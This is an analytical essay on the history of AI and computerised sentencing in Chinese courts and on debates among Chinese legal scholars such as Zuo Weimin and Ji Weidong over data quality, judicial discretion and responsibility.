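# Chinese legal scholars on AI judges and the Supreme People's Court's policy

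## How computers entered Chinese courts, 1983 to 2017

Judicial AI is software that assists judges or does part of their work, such as finding law and earlier cases, checking evidence, proposing sentences and drafting judgments. Chinese courts have promoted it more actively than most, led by the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, which also sets policy for every court below it. Since about 2017, leading Chinese legal scholars have argued over whether the software works and whether it may ever decide a case. Zuo Weimin of Sichuan University doubted the data and the results. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University feared that it would undermine judges' discretion (the room to choose among outcomes that the law allows), responsibility and courtroom argument. The SPC's position, which it formalized in Opinions in 2022, is that AI may assist judges but may not replace them.

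Chinese lawyers had been trying to computerise sentencing for about thirty years when the argument about AI judges began. Some wanted this because they did not trust judges with discretion.

### Who decides a case

China has four levels of courts: basic courts in districts and counties, intermediate courts in cities, a high court in each province, and the Supreme People's Court. A single judge hears simple cases, and a panel of three or more, sometimes including lay members, hears harder ones. Every court also has an adjudication committee, a body of senior judges under the court's president, which can take over a difficult case from the panel and decide it, although most of its members never saw the trial. Reuters, in *Justice at the Click of a Mouse in China*, described these committees as a mix of judges and Communist Party officials, though many members are both.

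The division chief, who heads the court's criminal or civil division and supervises its judges, ranks between the panel and the committee. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *The Practical Possibility and Essential Limitation of Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judicial Adjudication*, found the same hierarchy in the software of courts in Heilongjiang province. Judges could see their own cases, while division chiefs and court leaders could see the progress of every judge under them. When a case neared its deadline, the system sent a warning or froze the case.

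Outsiders can also put pressure on a judge through the judge's superiors. *Rule by Law*, a newspaper portrait of a judge surnamed Li, describes a city official forwarding a company's letter to Li's supervisor with "Please pay attention" written in the margin. Li put the letter in the file and did nothing. Article 131 of the constitution forbids officials, organisations and individuals to interfere, but it grants independence to "the people's courts". Liu Zifan (2022), in *Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, reads the clause as covering each judge as well. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which a judge's superiors inside the court do not count as outsiders.

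The SPC hears appeals, but it steers the lower courts mostly through written policy. It publishes a reform programme every five years, follows it with circulars and guiding opinions, and expects the provincial high courts to carry them out. Courts can act on these documents quickly. *Supreme People's Court Maps Future Judicial Reforms*, by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes how one item was carried out, a requirement that courts hold hearings on death-penalty appeals. The SPC issued a circular on the procedure on 7 December 2005, and by 26 January the high courts of Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Hainan had announced they were holding such hearings.

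Sentencing followed the same pattern a little later. Zuo Weimin (2010), in *Reform of China's Sentencing Procedure*, lists an SPC decision from September 2007, which required courts to write sentencing guidelines, and trial rules on procedure from August 2008. A new five-year outline followed in 2009. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *The Limits of Sentencing Discretion*, counts the resulting guidelines among the most important documents shaping how basic courts sentence.

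### Expert systems

In 1983 Gong Xiangrui, a constitutional scholar at Peking University, and Li Keqiang, later China's premier, published the article "The Computerization of Legal Work". According to Ji Weidong (2021), in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, the Chinese idea of a legal database that would help with trials began with this article. In 1985 postgraduates at Peking University built a search system for foreign-related law that grew into a well-known commercial database.

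In 1986 two Shanghai scholars, Zhu Huarong and Xiao Kaiquan, won state research funding for a "computer-aided sentencing expert system". In an expert system, people write the law as rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the program applies them to the facts a user enters, without learning from data. Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University led the development of a practical expert system for criminal law in 1993. It had three parts, for looking up the law, identifying the crime from the facts, and working out the sentence. Ji reports that more than 100 courts, prosecution offices and law firms adopted it.

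In *A Jurisprudential Analysis of AI in Adjudication*, Yang Yanchao credits the term "robot judge" to a book on legal reasoning that Zhang Baosheng published in 2000, when no program could have conducted a trial. In 2001, Gui Qiquan and co-authors looked forward to a robot judge that would assist the human judge.

The SPC, meanwhile, was buying ordinary office equipment. Its reform outline of October 1999 required courts to use computers for trial records, files, personnel and statistics by the end of 2001, and gave the SPC three years to build a network linking it to the high and intermediate courts. Rules and a construction plan for that network followed in 2002. Without this work, the later systems would have had no digital records to process.

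### Computer sentencing at Zichuan

The first system to make news abroad came from the basic court of Zichuan, a district of the city of Zibo in Shandong province. The court began computer sentencing in March 2004, with the judge entering the features of a crime and the software calculating a sentence. (Ji dates the start to 2006, when the foreign press noticed.) According to Liu Yu-wei and Liou Hann-rong's *Reflection and Debate on Criminal Sentencing Policy*, the court sorted some 1,300 finished cases into 11 types of crime, including theft, bribery and robbery, and entered the course of each crime and its sentence as a yardstick for new cases.

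In their example, a man had wounded someone with a blade and then turned himself in. The judge typed in that the defendant had caused injury, and the program classified the offence as intentional injury and proposed a sentence of six months. When the judge added "surrender", the program reduced the sentence by 30 per cent, to 4.2 months. The process took three minutes.

By September 2006 the software covered about 100 crimes, including murder and offences against state security, and judges had used it in more than 1,500 cases, according to Reuters. It is less clear how far the software bound them. Liu and Liou write that the program was the real judge. But AFP's *Software Does The Job Quicker For Chinese Judges* (2006), drawing on the state-run China Daily, reported that judges could still depart from the result where they saw something particular in a case. Both accounts may be right if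 judges rarely did so.

The court's president, Wang Jiandong, said that judges in a rural, mountainous region were generally of low professional quality and often abused their discretion, and that software would hold them to a common standard. Ji was wary of computer sentencing in general but thought this reason made the effort worth taking seriously. Wang Hongmei, a chief judge at the court, blamed the abuse on corruption and poor training, and wanted to end "different penalties for the same crimes". Some Chinese newspapers called the scheme a farce that showed only how lazy the court was.

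The complaints about judges were a national matter. In October 2006, the SPC's president, Xiao Yang, said that some judges took bribes and that corruption had "tarnished the reputation of the courts", according to China Daily's *Top justice targets judicial misconduct* (2006). The law also gave judges little guidance. Yu Ping's *Sentencing and computation of punishment* (2008) found that the criminal law had no specific prescriptions on sentencing and that practice varied from court to court.

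Wu later measured how much the choice of judge mattered in nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The judge's identity explained 5 to 11 per cent of the differences in sentence. Most judges sentenced much as their colleagues did, but a minority strayed far, some of them for several types of crime. The spread may well have been wider in rural Shandong. Still, the finding suggests a problem with particular judges more than with discretion as such, and a formula applied to every judge is poorly targeted at that problem.

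Software like Zichuan's is also a weak guard against bribery, because the judge types in the facts of the case. A judge who wanted to help a defendant could enter "surrender" when the defendant had not surrendered.

### Smart courts

Ten years later the courts had a second, more respectable reason, which was that they had too many cases. Local courts had concluded 8.1 million in 2006, according to China Daily's *Facts and figures* (2007). In May 2015 a reform required courts to register every proper filing instead of screening it first, and Yang reports that this brought 1.13 million new cases that month, 29 per cent more than a year earlier. At the same time, a quota on judges cut their number from over 210,000 to about 120,000 by July 2017, so the reformers had themselves caused much of the shortage.

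In 2016 the SPC named its programme for running court work on networked data and software "smart court". Yu Miao, Lu Jiao and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Application Development and Technological Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Sentencing* that two national plans for information technology had made AI in the courts part of state strategy. In 2017 the SPC issued Opinions on speeding up the programme. Li Lin and Tian He (2017), in their *Report on the Informatization of Chinese Courts*, treat the mining of judicial data as central to the programme. The data came from the courts' own systems, which by then recorded a case from registration to enforcement, and from China Judgments Online, the SPC's public database of judgments.

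The new tools all learned from past cases, whereas the earlier expert systems had relied on rules that people wrote by hand. Beijing's high court introduced "Intelligence Judge" (睿法官) to make trials more efficient. Such systems typically offer like-case matching, which finds similar past cases so that judges decide like cases alike.

Courts can also use case matching to supervise judges. Shuai describes systems that compare a judge's draft outcome with like cases from the same court and the courts above it. If the outcome differs markedly from 85 per cent of them, the system warns the judge. If the judge insists, it sends the judgment to the division chief for discussion, and in some courts the case cannot move to the next stage or goes on towards the adjudication committee. The judge still makes the decision, but now has to justify disagreeing with the software to a superior. Shuai expected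 judges to take the easier course and conform.

### Shanghai's 206 system

The most ambitious project of these years dealt with criminal evidence. On 6 February 2017 Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Communist Party commission that oversees police, prosecutors and courts, visited Shanghai's high court and told it to build software for criminal cases. The project was named 206, after the date. The court worked with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, and with the city's police and prosecutors, who were also to use the software.

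The software first uses character recognition to convert scanned pages of the case file into text, and language software to extract the people, acts and objects that matter legally. It then checks each piece of evidence against a checklist for the crime in question and issues a warning if the evidence falls short. Shanghai wrote separate checklists for opening a case, arrest, the end of the investigation, prosecution and trial. For the first seven crimes, these contained 1,039 rules in total. The software next compares the pieces of evidence with one another to test whether they form a complete chain, and flags any contradictions.

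Other modules assess whether the case meets the conditions for arrest, how dangerous the suspect is and whether officers followed procedure. The system also gives the judge similar cases, draft documents and a proposed sentence. In theft cases, a model trained on 300,000 earlier theft cases proposes the sentence.

So judges no longer type in "surrender", as they did at Zichuan. The software has to find it in the case file, and Shuai points out that this easily goes wrong. A program recognises the phrase "voluntarily surrendered", but it may not recognise that a suspect who ran to the police station after a scolding from an older sister also surrendered, and so it may miss a ground for a lighter sentence.

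Liu Zifan worries more that the police, prosecutors and judges share the system. Prosecutors are supposed to check the work of the police, and judges the work of both. If all three run the same evidence through the same software, each will tend to get the same answer as the one before. The courts' leaders saw the shared standard as a gain because it forced the police to collect evidence properly from the start. A common checklist probably catches more careless omissions, but an error in the checklist itself would pass all three stages.

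Cui Yadong, then president of Shanghai's high court, argued confidently for such tools in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (2017). Legal formalism treats a judgment as a deduction from a rule and a set of facts, so a machine that follows the logic can reach a just result. Cui knew the old objection that this makes the judge a vending machine. Legal realism holds that judges decide from experience, which to Cui meant that AI should look for patterns in their past decisions. He chose a middle position, the "open texture" theory, in which logic has a role but also limits. The system would decide easy cases by applying rules. In hard cases, it would form a first answer from the rules, the parties' statements and common sense, then test it against precedents.

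Cui made two practical arguments for AI. The first was that judges are overworked, and that software, which remembers and searches better than any person, frees them for difficult reasoning and for discretion. The second was that judges themselves are a risk, because people differ and so do their judgments. AI has no material desires or feelings and outsiders cannot corrupt it, so he thought it would reduce arbitrariness and favouritism. These arguments conflict, because judges should be able to switch off a tool that assists them but not one that restrains them, and Cui wanted the same system to do both. Others also expected a great deal from automation. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a Leiden dissertation on the years 2013 to 2022, finds that the whole reform rested on a conviction that automation would turn the administration of justice into a real science.

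The early evidence on the software was thin. Its trial run began on 3 May 2017 with four crimes and 25 pilot bodies: 6 courts, 6 prosecution offices and 13 police units. By the end of October they had entered 65 cases with 20,192 pieces of evidence, and the software had found 48 flaws, less than one per case and about one for every 420 pieces of evidence. That count doesn't show whether the files had few flaws or the software missed many, or how many of the 48 an attentive prosecutor would have caught anyway. Meng Jianzhu had already praised Shanghai on 10 July, about ten weeks into the trial, telling a national meeting on judicial reform that it was the first to dare to eat the crab, a Chinese idiom for being the first to try something risky.

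## Zuo Weimin on why legal AI disappointed in practice, 2018 to 2019

By 2018 Chinese courts had bought a lot of software, but there was little independent evidence of whether judges used it. Zuo Weimin (2019) collected some in *Hot and Cold* and concluded that legal AI was much discussed in China but little used. He thought the reverse was true in the United States.

### Judges who used something else

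Interest in legal AI grew among officials, courts and scholars. Premier Li Keqiang promised support for AI in the government's work report of March 2017, and a national AI plan followed in July. The high courts of Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui signed an agreement with iFlytek, the company behind the 206 system. Zuo, who reviewed grant applications for the science ministry, was astonished by the sums on offer for courtroom technology. He also searched China's main database of academic papers for work on law and AI. Before 2016, he found 10 to 15 papers in some years and fewer than ten in many others. He found 62 for 2016 and 288 for 2017.

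Much of this literature had little to do with courts. It dealt with whether an AI could be a legal person or sit on a company's board, or how to punish a robot. Yu Chengfeng (2018), in *The "Death" of Law*, one of the articles on Zuo's list, argued that law works because its rules stay the same even when people break them, so everyone knows what to expect, whereas machine learning revises its expectations with each new batch of data. Yu feared that code would take law's place. The paper count therefore shows that the profession was excited, but it is weak evidence of what lawyers expected from software for judges.

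Zuo talked to judges about how legal AI worked in practice. In a city he calls C, in a province he calls S (probably Chengdu in Sichuan, where he teaches), some judges said their like-case matching system had obvious faults. Its matches were imprecise, and its cases came from a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and clustered in certain years, with none from others. Many judges had to use commercial search services on the public internet instead. In Jiangsu, some judges in basic courts said they did not use the province's "smart trial" system at all. On the 206 system, Zuo relied on another scholar, Liu Pinxin, who found that it mostly checked the form of evidence and struggled with the substance.

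Zuo doesn't say how many judges he spoke to, how he chose them or how often the software failed. Nobody ran the same searches on the courts' software and the commercial services. Still, the complaints are specific. The best evidence among them is probably that judges turned to commercial services, since busy judges would be unlikely to do that if the courts' software worked.

It also shows that judges wanted such a tool. *The Emergence and Effects of the Spontaneous Use of Precedent* (Gu Peidong, 2018) described people on all sides of a case looking up earlier judgments without instruction from above, a habit that spread once judgments were online. Litigants pick the cases that help them, and Gu thought the resulting competition improved how courts apply the law.

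Legal AI may have disappointed partly because programmers had no firm definition of a like case. The SPC supplied one in guiding opinions of July 2020, after courts had been using matching software for years. Wang Yan and Sun Muran of the law firm Han Kun explain in their commentary on the opinions that the two cases must be similar in their basic facts, the issues in dispute and the questions of law. Software that looks for similar wording can easily miss all three. For example, two theft cases may read almost identically even though the only dispute in one is whether the defendant was there, and in the other what the stolen goods were worth.

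### What the judgments leave out

China should have had an advantage in data. The SPC opened China Judgments Online in 2013, and Zuo calls it the world's largest database of its kind. He writes that European courts generally don't put their judgments online, which is too sweeping, since many publish at least a selection. In the United States, plea bargains settle at least 90 per cent of felony cases, and juries give no reasons. But Zuo then lists three faults in the Chinese data, each of which would cause a different kind of error in a model.

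Tsinghua University (2018), in slides on language software for law, gives the example of a man who quarrels with an acquaintance, presses a pillow over the victim's face, cuts the victim with a kitchen knife and leaves with a phone worth 493 yuan. From a description like this, the model has to predict the relevant articles of the criminal law, the charge (intentional homicide) and the sentence (ten years in prison and three years' loss of political rights). One version makes these predictions in an order modelled on a judge's reasoning, using each answer to help produce the next. Training adjusts the model on a large number of past cases until its answers resemble the courts' decisions, which are its only standard of what is correct.

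Zuo's first complaint is that courts publish some kinds of case much more fully than others. Drunk driving is well covered, while official corruption and suits against the government are not. If courts left out cases at random, a model would merely have less to learn from, but if they leave out the awkward ones, its predictions will be skewed. Suppose that citizens win 30 of every 100 suits against the government, and that courts publish all 70 defeats but only 10 of the victories. A model trained on those 80 cases would put a citizen's chance of winning at one in eight. A larger database filled in the same way would make the model more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

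A statistician could correct for this if anyone knew what was missing. He Ting's *A Methodological Review of the Use of Judgments in Legal Research* (2022) examined criminal-law articles in leading journals and found that this was a general problem. By December 2020 the database held more than 100 million documents, but it was unclear how many existed in total and doubtful how well the database represented them.

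The second fault is that a judgment records little of how the court reached its decision. The discussions of the panel and the adjudication committee stay inside the court, as do judges' internal reports on their cases. Suppose a panel wants to suspend a thief's sentence and the committee insists on prison. The published judgment gives reasons for prison and omits the disagreement of the judges who heard the case. If the next panel gets its way on the same facts, the model is trained on two identical cases with opposite results. It will either treat the difference as noise or link it to an irrelevant detail in the text.

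Wu Xuyang (2018), in *Legal-Philosophical Reflections on Law and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that judges rely on internal rules and meeting minutes that never appear in their judgments. If a high court quietly changed its approach to small drug offences, for example, sentences would change without any explanation in the judgments. Wu also noticed that some judges kept their reasons as short as possible, partly because they had too many cases and partly because the judgments would go online. Publication therefore made more judgments available as data but reduced the reasoning in some of them.

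Zuo's last objection to the data is that the courts' written reasons may not be the real ones, and readers can't tell what political or social considerations lie behind them. A court might reject a claim over seized land because it fears protests, or because an official has written to a judge's superior, and then write that the evidence was insufficient. A model would learn that evidence of this kind is insufficient, and would apply that standard to claims where there was no such pressure.

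Whether that counts as an error depends on what the model is for. A model that had absorbed the effects of political pressure would be useful to a lawyer who wants to know the likely result, but not to a judge who wants to know the right one.

These faults may matter less for software that the courts train on their own data. According to Wu Xuyang, the courts' internal network held 60 million documents in June 2017, while the public site held nearly 30 million. Training on the internal documents could avoid much of the under-publication, and in principle the courts could add the committee's minutes too, but political motives that nobody wrote down would still be missing.

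Public access to judgments later got worse. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* reports that the number of new judgments online fell sharply over three years, and that a leaked SPC document circulated in December 2023 told courts to upload all their judgments to an internal database. The courts may therefore have gained better training material, while outside scholars lost much of their ability to check the results.

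Even a complete database of judgments would contain plain mistakes. In 2020 a well-known legal blogger accused at least 20 courts of citing an SPC opinion that did not exist, according to Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* (2020). A model trained on those judgments could learn to cite it too.

### Borrowed tools and American results

Zuo also blamed the technology. Nearly all the products on the market used general-purpose methods, with little adjustment for law. Developers who did build something for lawyers tended to get stuck on the knowledge graph, a map of legal concepts that a program can use to identify, for example, surrender as a ground for a lighter sentence. People still built these maps by hand, from the top down, and attempts to have software build them from documents had made no real progress. A map built by hand covers only the areas of law that someone has had time to work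 through, and somebody has to revise it whenever the law changes.

Zuo also blamed a shortage of talent. He argued that the best AI engineers went to internet companies or finance, and that most of those who ended up in legal AI had no better choice or did not plan to stay.

Zuo's evidence that the Americans did better is uneven. The boldest claims come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on bail decisions. Zuo reports that it analysed more than 150,000 felony cases. Following the program could cut the number of people locked up by 25 per cent without increasing crime, or cut crime by 20 per cent without locking up more people, which he says would be like adding over 20,000 police officers.

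The paper's headline figures, for New York City, are higher, at up to 42 per cent fewer people in jail or up to 24.8 per cent less crime. Zuo's numbers appear to come from a second analysis in the same paper, which covers felony defendants in large urban counties across the country. He overstated the scope of the result, though not its size. He writes of bail and parole and of America's crime rate, while the paper deals only with defendants awaiting trial and what they do if a judge releases them. In the New York figures, "crime" means failing to appear in court. Both sets of figures come from simulations, since no court had let the program make its decisions.

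The bail researchers also had missing data, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have skipped a court date if released. But they knew which outcomes were missing. Cases also reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved by looking at similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. Anyone working from China Judgments Online has a harder task, because they can't tell which cases are missing.

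Zuo cites several other successes. A study of 280,000 cases in New Orleans found that a good algorithm could lower re-arrests by 5 to 9 per cent. A program run on two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of the outcomes and 71.9 per cent of the justices' votes, against 66 per cent for legal experts. That lead is modest, and a program that always guessed "overturned" would do fairly well, because in recent decades the Court has overturned most of the rulings it reviewed. In a contest over five confidentiality agreements, software from the company LawGeex found 95 per cent of the problems in 26 seconds, while 20 lawyers averaged 85 per cent and took 92 minutes.

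None of these was a court using AI to decide a case. Zuo was comparing tools available to Chinese judges in their work with results American researchers and companies got in tests, where tools usually look better.

American courts did use risk assessment, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. According to Zuo, some versions factored in where defendants lived, whether people close to them had criminal records, and even whether they had travelled by plane before secondary school. In Wisconsin, one such program rated Eric Loomis high-risk. He challenged its use, and in June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Zuo guessed that the justices were not yet confident enough about AI to rule on it, but this is speculation, since the Court seldom explains such refusals. The case also fits poorly with the idea that legal AI was going well in the United States.

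Later research suggests that the effect of legal AI depends on how judges react to its advice as well as on how well it predicts. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 per cent. One likely reason is that judges can point to the algorithm in their defence if the defendant later commits a violent crime. Chinese judges whose software reports unusual decisions to the division chief have even more reason to agree with it.

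### Statistics or doctrine

Despite his criticisms, Zuo wanted legal AI to succeed. Western tools worked in only a few areas of law, and he thought China's optimism about technology and mass of court data could help it overtake the West in more. The obstacle he cared about most was legal education. Chinese law professors asked how their own field should regulate AI, but few of them understood how it worked. At a European conference on empirical legal research, he had watched professors of all ages spend a full day learning statistics before the talks began. In China, the leading law journals rarely accepted empirical research. He wanted law schools to hire statisticians and computer scientists and to teach courses on legal data, and had begun trying this himself.

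Liu Yanhong, a criminal lawyer at Southeast University, was just as tired of the hype but drew nearly the opposite lesson in *A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research* (2019). She accused her colleagues of calling anything automatic "AI". They had treated a fatal accident with a factory machine at Volkswagen in 2015 as a robot killing, and had classed theft from cash machines, which China has had since 1987, as crime in the age of AI. She saw the fear that algorithms would replace human law as one of many phantoms scholars had imagined.

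Liu's sharpest criticism concerns criminal liability for robots. Some scholars proposed deleting a robot's data or destroying the robot as punishment. She replied that repair shops wipe and scrap devices every day without this being criminal punishment, and that a machine that feels no pain cannot be punished. If machines ever became cleverer than people and acted on their own will, she saw no reason why they would accept laws people wrote for them.

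She wrote less about judicial AI. She thought replacing a typing clerk with speech recognition was no greater a change than the clerk's earlier move from handwriting to a keyboard, and that software for finding cases or guiding sentencing at most supported human judgment. She also thought that anyone who distrusts judges for being arbitrary should distrust the software more, because developers can hide their own prejudices and commercial interests in it, and a defendant will find these harder to challenge. Courts had rushed to use such systems before deciding why they needed them.

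Her solution was legal doctrine, which fits new facts into the existing system of rules. That works well for the cash machines, but it would not have helped the judges in Zuo's city understand why their search results kept coming from Henan. Zuo's case for statistics is stronger on that problem.

Wu Xuyang, a law professor at Xiamen University who had visited several legal AI start-ups and advised some of them, was more patient with the technology. Wu put the products of the time at the level of a first- or second-year law student, useful to a judge's assistant for little besides gathering material. They were weakest at establishing facts. Many had one party tick boxes about an accident or a dismissal and based their conclusions on the answers, which the other party had no chance to contest. A model trained on past cases would also struggle with new kinds of dispute, and with cases where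 most people would feel that following the rule is wrong.

Wu concluded that deep learning from big data could assist lawyers but could not replace them. Wu limited this conclusion to that method and attributed most of the faults to immature technology. For the next twenty or thirty years, Wu expected people and software to work together, with people handling the facts and the hard cases. After that, a better method might match human lawyers or even find ways of settling disputes that no lawyer had thought of, much as the program AlphaGo had surprised masters of the board game Go.

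In one scenario Wu imagined, AI might surpass lawyers if a system monitored nearly every moment of people's lives and uploaded the records to a database, giving the software the knowledge of society it lacked. That would leave people with little privacy. Better technology would also not resolve all of Zuo's complaint. Even if engineers one day automate the building of knowledge graphs, only the courts can decide to release the minutes of an adjudication committee.

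## Ji Weidong on discretion, responsibility and legal argument, 2018 to 2019

Zuo complained about software that worked badly, but Ji Weidong worried more about software that would one day work well enough for judges to trust it. In *The Change of Judicial Power*, published in Chinese in 2018 and in English in 2021, Ji strongly supported programs that help judges search and keep them from overlooking things. He objected to programs that judges must base their decisions on, and above all to those that write the judgment. In 2019 he proposed an alternative, software that would deal with the arguments in a case as well as the rules.

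### What a sentencing program leaves out

Ji had joked about computer sentencing as early as 1993, in a long essay on legal procedure. He wrote that China's imperial codes fixed punishments so closely that judges had almost no range to choose from. "Unfortunately, electronic computers had not been invented at that time", he added, or the ancestors might have designed the software themselves. The codes were meant to stop officials from acting arbitrarily, but Ji thought they also suppressed choice, and that procedure is valuable because it leaves room for choice. When the court at Zichuan began calculating sentences, he saw the old habit of restricting judges' choices continuing with a new tool. He thought this habit explained why the idea caught on so easily in China.

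That explanation is hard to test. *Smart courts, smart justice?* instead credits Marxist-Leninist ideas about law and courts. Ji's own historical account gives this some support, since it mentions a 1977 Soviet research project on automation and law, but it also lists legal expert systems from the United States, Britain and Japan. Many countries wanted to build such programs, so the question is why Chinese courts used one in sentencing. Distrust of poorly trained and corrupt judges, which Ji also describes, may be enough to explain that.

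Ji mainly objects that sentencing software treats the law as a closed set of rules. The software can apply a rule to facts and measure how closely a case resembles earlier ones, but it has no good way to represent what he calls meta-rules, which determine which of two valid norms takes priority. It also tends to exclude considerations not listed in any rule, such as natural justice, the prevention of crime or the interests at stake.

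Zhao Chunhua's case, which Ji does not discuss, shows the difficulty. She ran a balloon-shooting stall in Tianjin, and a court sentenced her to three and a half years in prison because six of her air guns were powerful enough to count as firearms. The court had applied the rule correctly, but after a public outcry the appeal court suspended the sentence. A program could easily have reached the first result. To reach the second, it would have needed a reason to let the harmlessness of the stall outweigh the legal threshold. A programmer could add an exception for fairground stalls, but only after somebody had noticed the injustice.

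Standard categories also leave out the local context of a case. A form may have a box for the victim's injuries but none for the twenty-year quarrel between two families that led to the fight. Chinese statutes add to the programmer's difficulties. Ji points out that they are often slogan-like, use both "should" and "must" for obligations, and leave words such as "reasonable" undefined. Local and departmental rules contradict one another. (The English version calls all this "suitable for computer processing", but the argument plainly requires "unsuitable".) A program has to define each term, so whoever writes it decides questions that the legislature left open.

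Ji rejected the defence that the United States had also mechanised sentencing through its Federal Sentencing Guidelines. He described the guidelines as closer to a manual for exercising discretion, with moral and policy aims that courts could review against the constitution. This description is a little generous, because the guidelines bound federal judges until the US Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, and many judges had complained about the rigidity that Ji feared.

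This suggests that a calculated number is the wrong form of help for judges, though it doesn't prove that they use their discretion well. Yu Ping (2007), in *Sentencing and Quantifying Sentence*, argued that a sentence expresses society's final assessment of an offender, which involves more than the length of a prison term, and that courts should decide it separately from guilt. Cai Xilei (2023), in *Foreign Experience and a Chinese Plan for Sentencing Information Systems*, proposes a more practical alternative, a system that shows the judge the most similar past cases, the factors that mattered in them and the spread of sentences, but leaves the choice to the judge. Courts in Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and several other countries have used such systems. Cai would add one to China's sentencing guidelines to make them less rigid. It would still carry over whatever was wrong with the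 earlier sentences, but a judge could at least see how much they varied.

### Who answers for the judgment

Ji's argument about responsibility starts with the privileges of judges. The law shields them from interference, gives them the final decision and protects them in office. They earn these privileges by passing a strict selection process, hearing both sides in public, and giving reasons that a higher court can review.

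When software drafts a judgment, the draft is formally only a reference text that the judge must check and correct. But Ji expects that judges will eventually rely heavily on these drafts, because they have too many cases, a legal deadline for each and the ordinary wish to save effort. The judge and the company that processes the data would then in effect be deciding together. If the judgment turns out badly, the judge can blame the program, and the rules that hold judges to account do not apply to the company, because it never held judicial office or heard the parties. Ji concedes that software also records every step, which might make it harder to dodge responsibility, but he doubts that the record helps much if the judge was no longer really deciding.

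Ji had observed some of this himself. Caseloads were growing at double-digit annual rates, and courts outsourced much of their data work. In June 2017 the Party commission that oversees the courts sent more than a dozen scholars to Shanghai, Nanjing and Guiyang to look at judicial reform, and Ji reports that the conversation kept shifting from institutions to technology.

Courts were also already using software to draft judgments. In *An Analysis of the Paths by Which AI Enters the Judicial Field*, Pan Yonglu (2018) reports that by December 2017, 307 criminal judges in 25 courts in Hainan province had used a sentencing system to produce 773 judgments and 299 other documents. The time they needed to write a judgment fell by about 70 per cent.

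Ji's claim that judges would rely heavily on the software was a prediction. The Hainan figures come to two or three judgments per judge, hardly enough to form a habit. The 70 per cent saving fits Ji's fear, but it also fits a judge who reads every draft closely and no longer has to type out the defendant's particulars. Telling these apart would require comparing the drafts with the signed judgments to see how many of the software's mistakes survived. Neither Ji nor Pan had such a comparison, and Shuai remarked in 2020 that few scholars had examined AI-assisted judging in Chinese practice in any depth.

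Zuo's interviews suggested the opposite, since some judges in Jiangsu did not use their system at all. Both findings can be true, because judges ignore poor software but may rely on good software. If so, the improvements Zuo hoped for would create the danger Ji feared. Better evidence became available only with language models, whose drafts are far more usable.

Ji may also have misidentified the second decision-maker, since a judge's superiors are more likely than a software company to care how a particular theft case ends. In a later article, *The Judge under Panoptic Surveillance*, Fan Chuanming argues that digital systems let supervisors follow a case at every stage, where they used to check mainly before and after, and that this pushes judges towards a merely formal uniformity. On this account, the software strengthens people who already had power over the judge, and the confusion over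 responsibility existed before the software did.

Ji's point about errors depends less on how judges behave. Some courts were using data from past cases to "correct" judgments that deviated from the usual pattern. If past judgments contain mistakes, such a system will flag correct decisions as deviations. It will also slow courts in discovering new rights and adjusting the law through cases. It would have treated the appeal court's decision in Zhao Chunhua's case as an outlier. The damage depends on what happens after a warning. If the judge only has to explain the departure, the law can still change, though with more effort.

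Ji proposed a legislative remedy. China was then revising its laws on judges and on the organisation of the courts, and he wanted them to define who takes part in judging, including judicial assistants, data departments and computer engineers, and what duties they have. He found that the drafts barely addressed the change. The revised court law of October 2018 did give assistants the task of drafting documents under a judge's guidance, and it directed courts to use more technology.

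*Problems and Responses in Building China's Judicial AI*, a 2018 article in the Shanghai journal Oriental Law, proposed a rule of this kind. It borrows from a February 2017 rule by China's health authorities, which lets AI assist a diagnosis but requires a qualified doctor to make the final one. The article argues that judges should likewise make the final decision, and that the software's abilities would then not need to be limited. If something went wrong, the judge who used the software would be presumed at fault and held responsible first, unless the judge could promptly prove that the developer or manufacturer caused the error. The court could later recover its losses from the developer or manufacturer.

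This closes the gap that Ji described, because someone is always held responsible. But it is hard on judges, who will rarely be able to prove a fault in a company's code. It also does not reduce the caseload, so judges with no time to check drafts will still not check them, and will now take the blame as well. Ji had identified this dilemma, in which a system must neither give judges too much responsibility nor let them escape it.

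### Weighing evidence

Ji writes that big data and AI will become the "guillotine" of courtroom debate. If a program has worked out the answer from the case file before the hearing, the parties have little reason to argue and the judge has little reason to listen. In a criminal trial, the hearing matters most for evidence. Under free evaluation of evidence, judges weigh proof by their own conviction, without fixed rules on what each item is worth, and they form that conviction largely by watching the defendant and witnesses answer questions.

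The older method gave each type of evidence a fixed weight. *Problems and Responses* cites the Carolina, the German criminal code of 1532, which treated a confession as full proof and one witness as half, so a conviction without a confession required two witnesses. Chinese law never went that far, but it never fully adopted free evaluation either. Under the criminal procedure law of the time, evidence had to be "reliable and sufficient". This meant that every fact relevant to guilt or sentence needed evidence, each item had to be verified by legal procedure, and the evidence as a whole had to exclude reasonable doubt. Judges can apply such a standard less rigidly by using their own sense of whether a witness is lying, but software works from the file alone. *Problems and Responses* argues that if the software has only the rules that people give it for rating evidence, the courts will move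 back towards fixed weights.

Pan, who worked at Shanghai's high court, was more hopeful about the city's 206 system but set a similar limit on its role. For example, the software detects that a suspect has not signed the notice of an autopsy report and does not accept the document until it is signed. The judge still decides whether a piece of evidence is credible.

Wrongful convictions give the other side a serious argument. Pan mentions some thirty major ones that Chinese courts had corrected over about ten years, and finds unclear facts and irregular or insufficient evidence behind them. Judges had been free to find that evidence convincing. A checklist that rejects a murder file that lacks a forensic report might have saved some of the defendants. This supports letting software block weak evidence, which protects the accused. Letting it declare strong evidence sufficient is different,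 because that can convict them.

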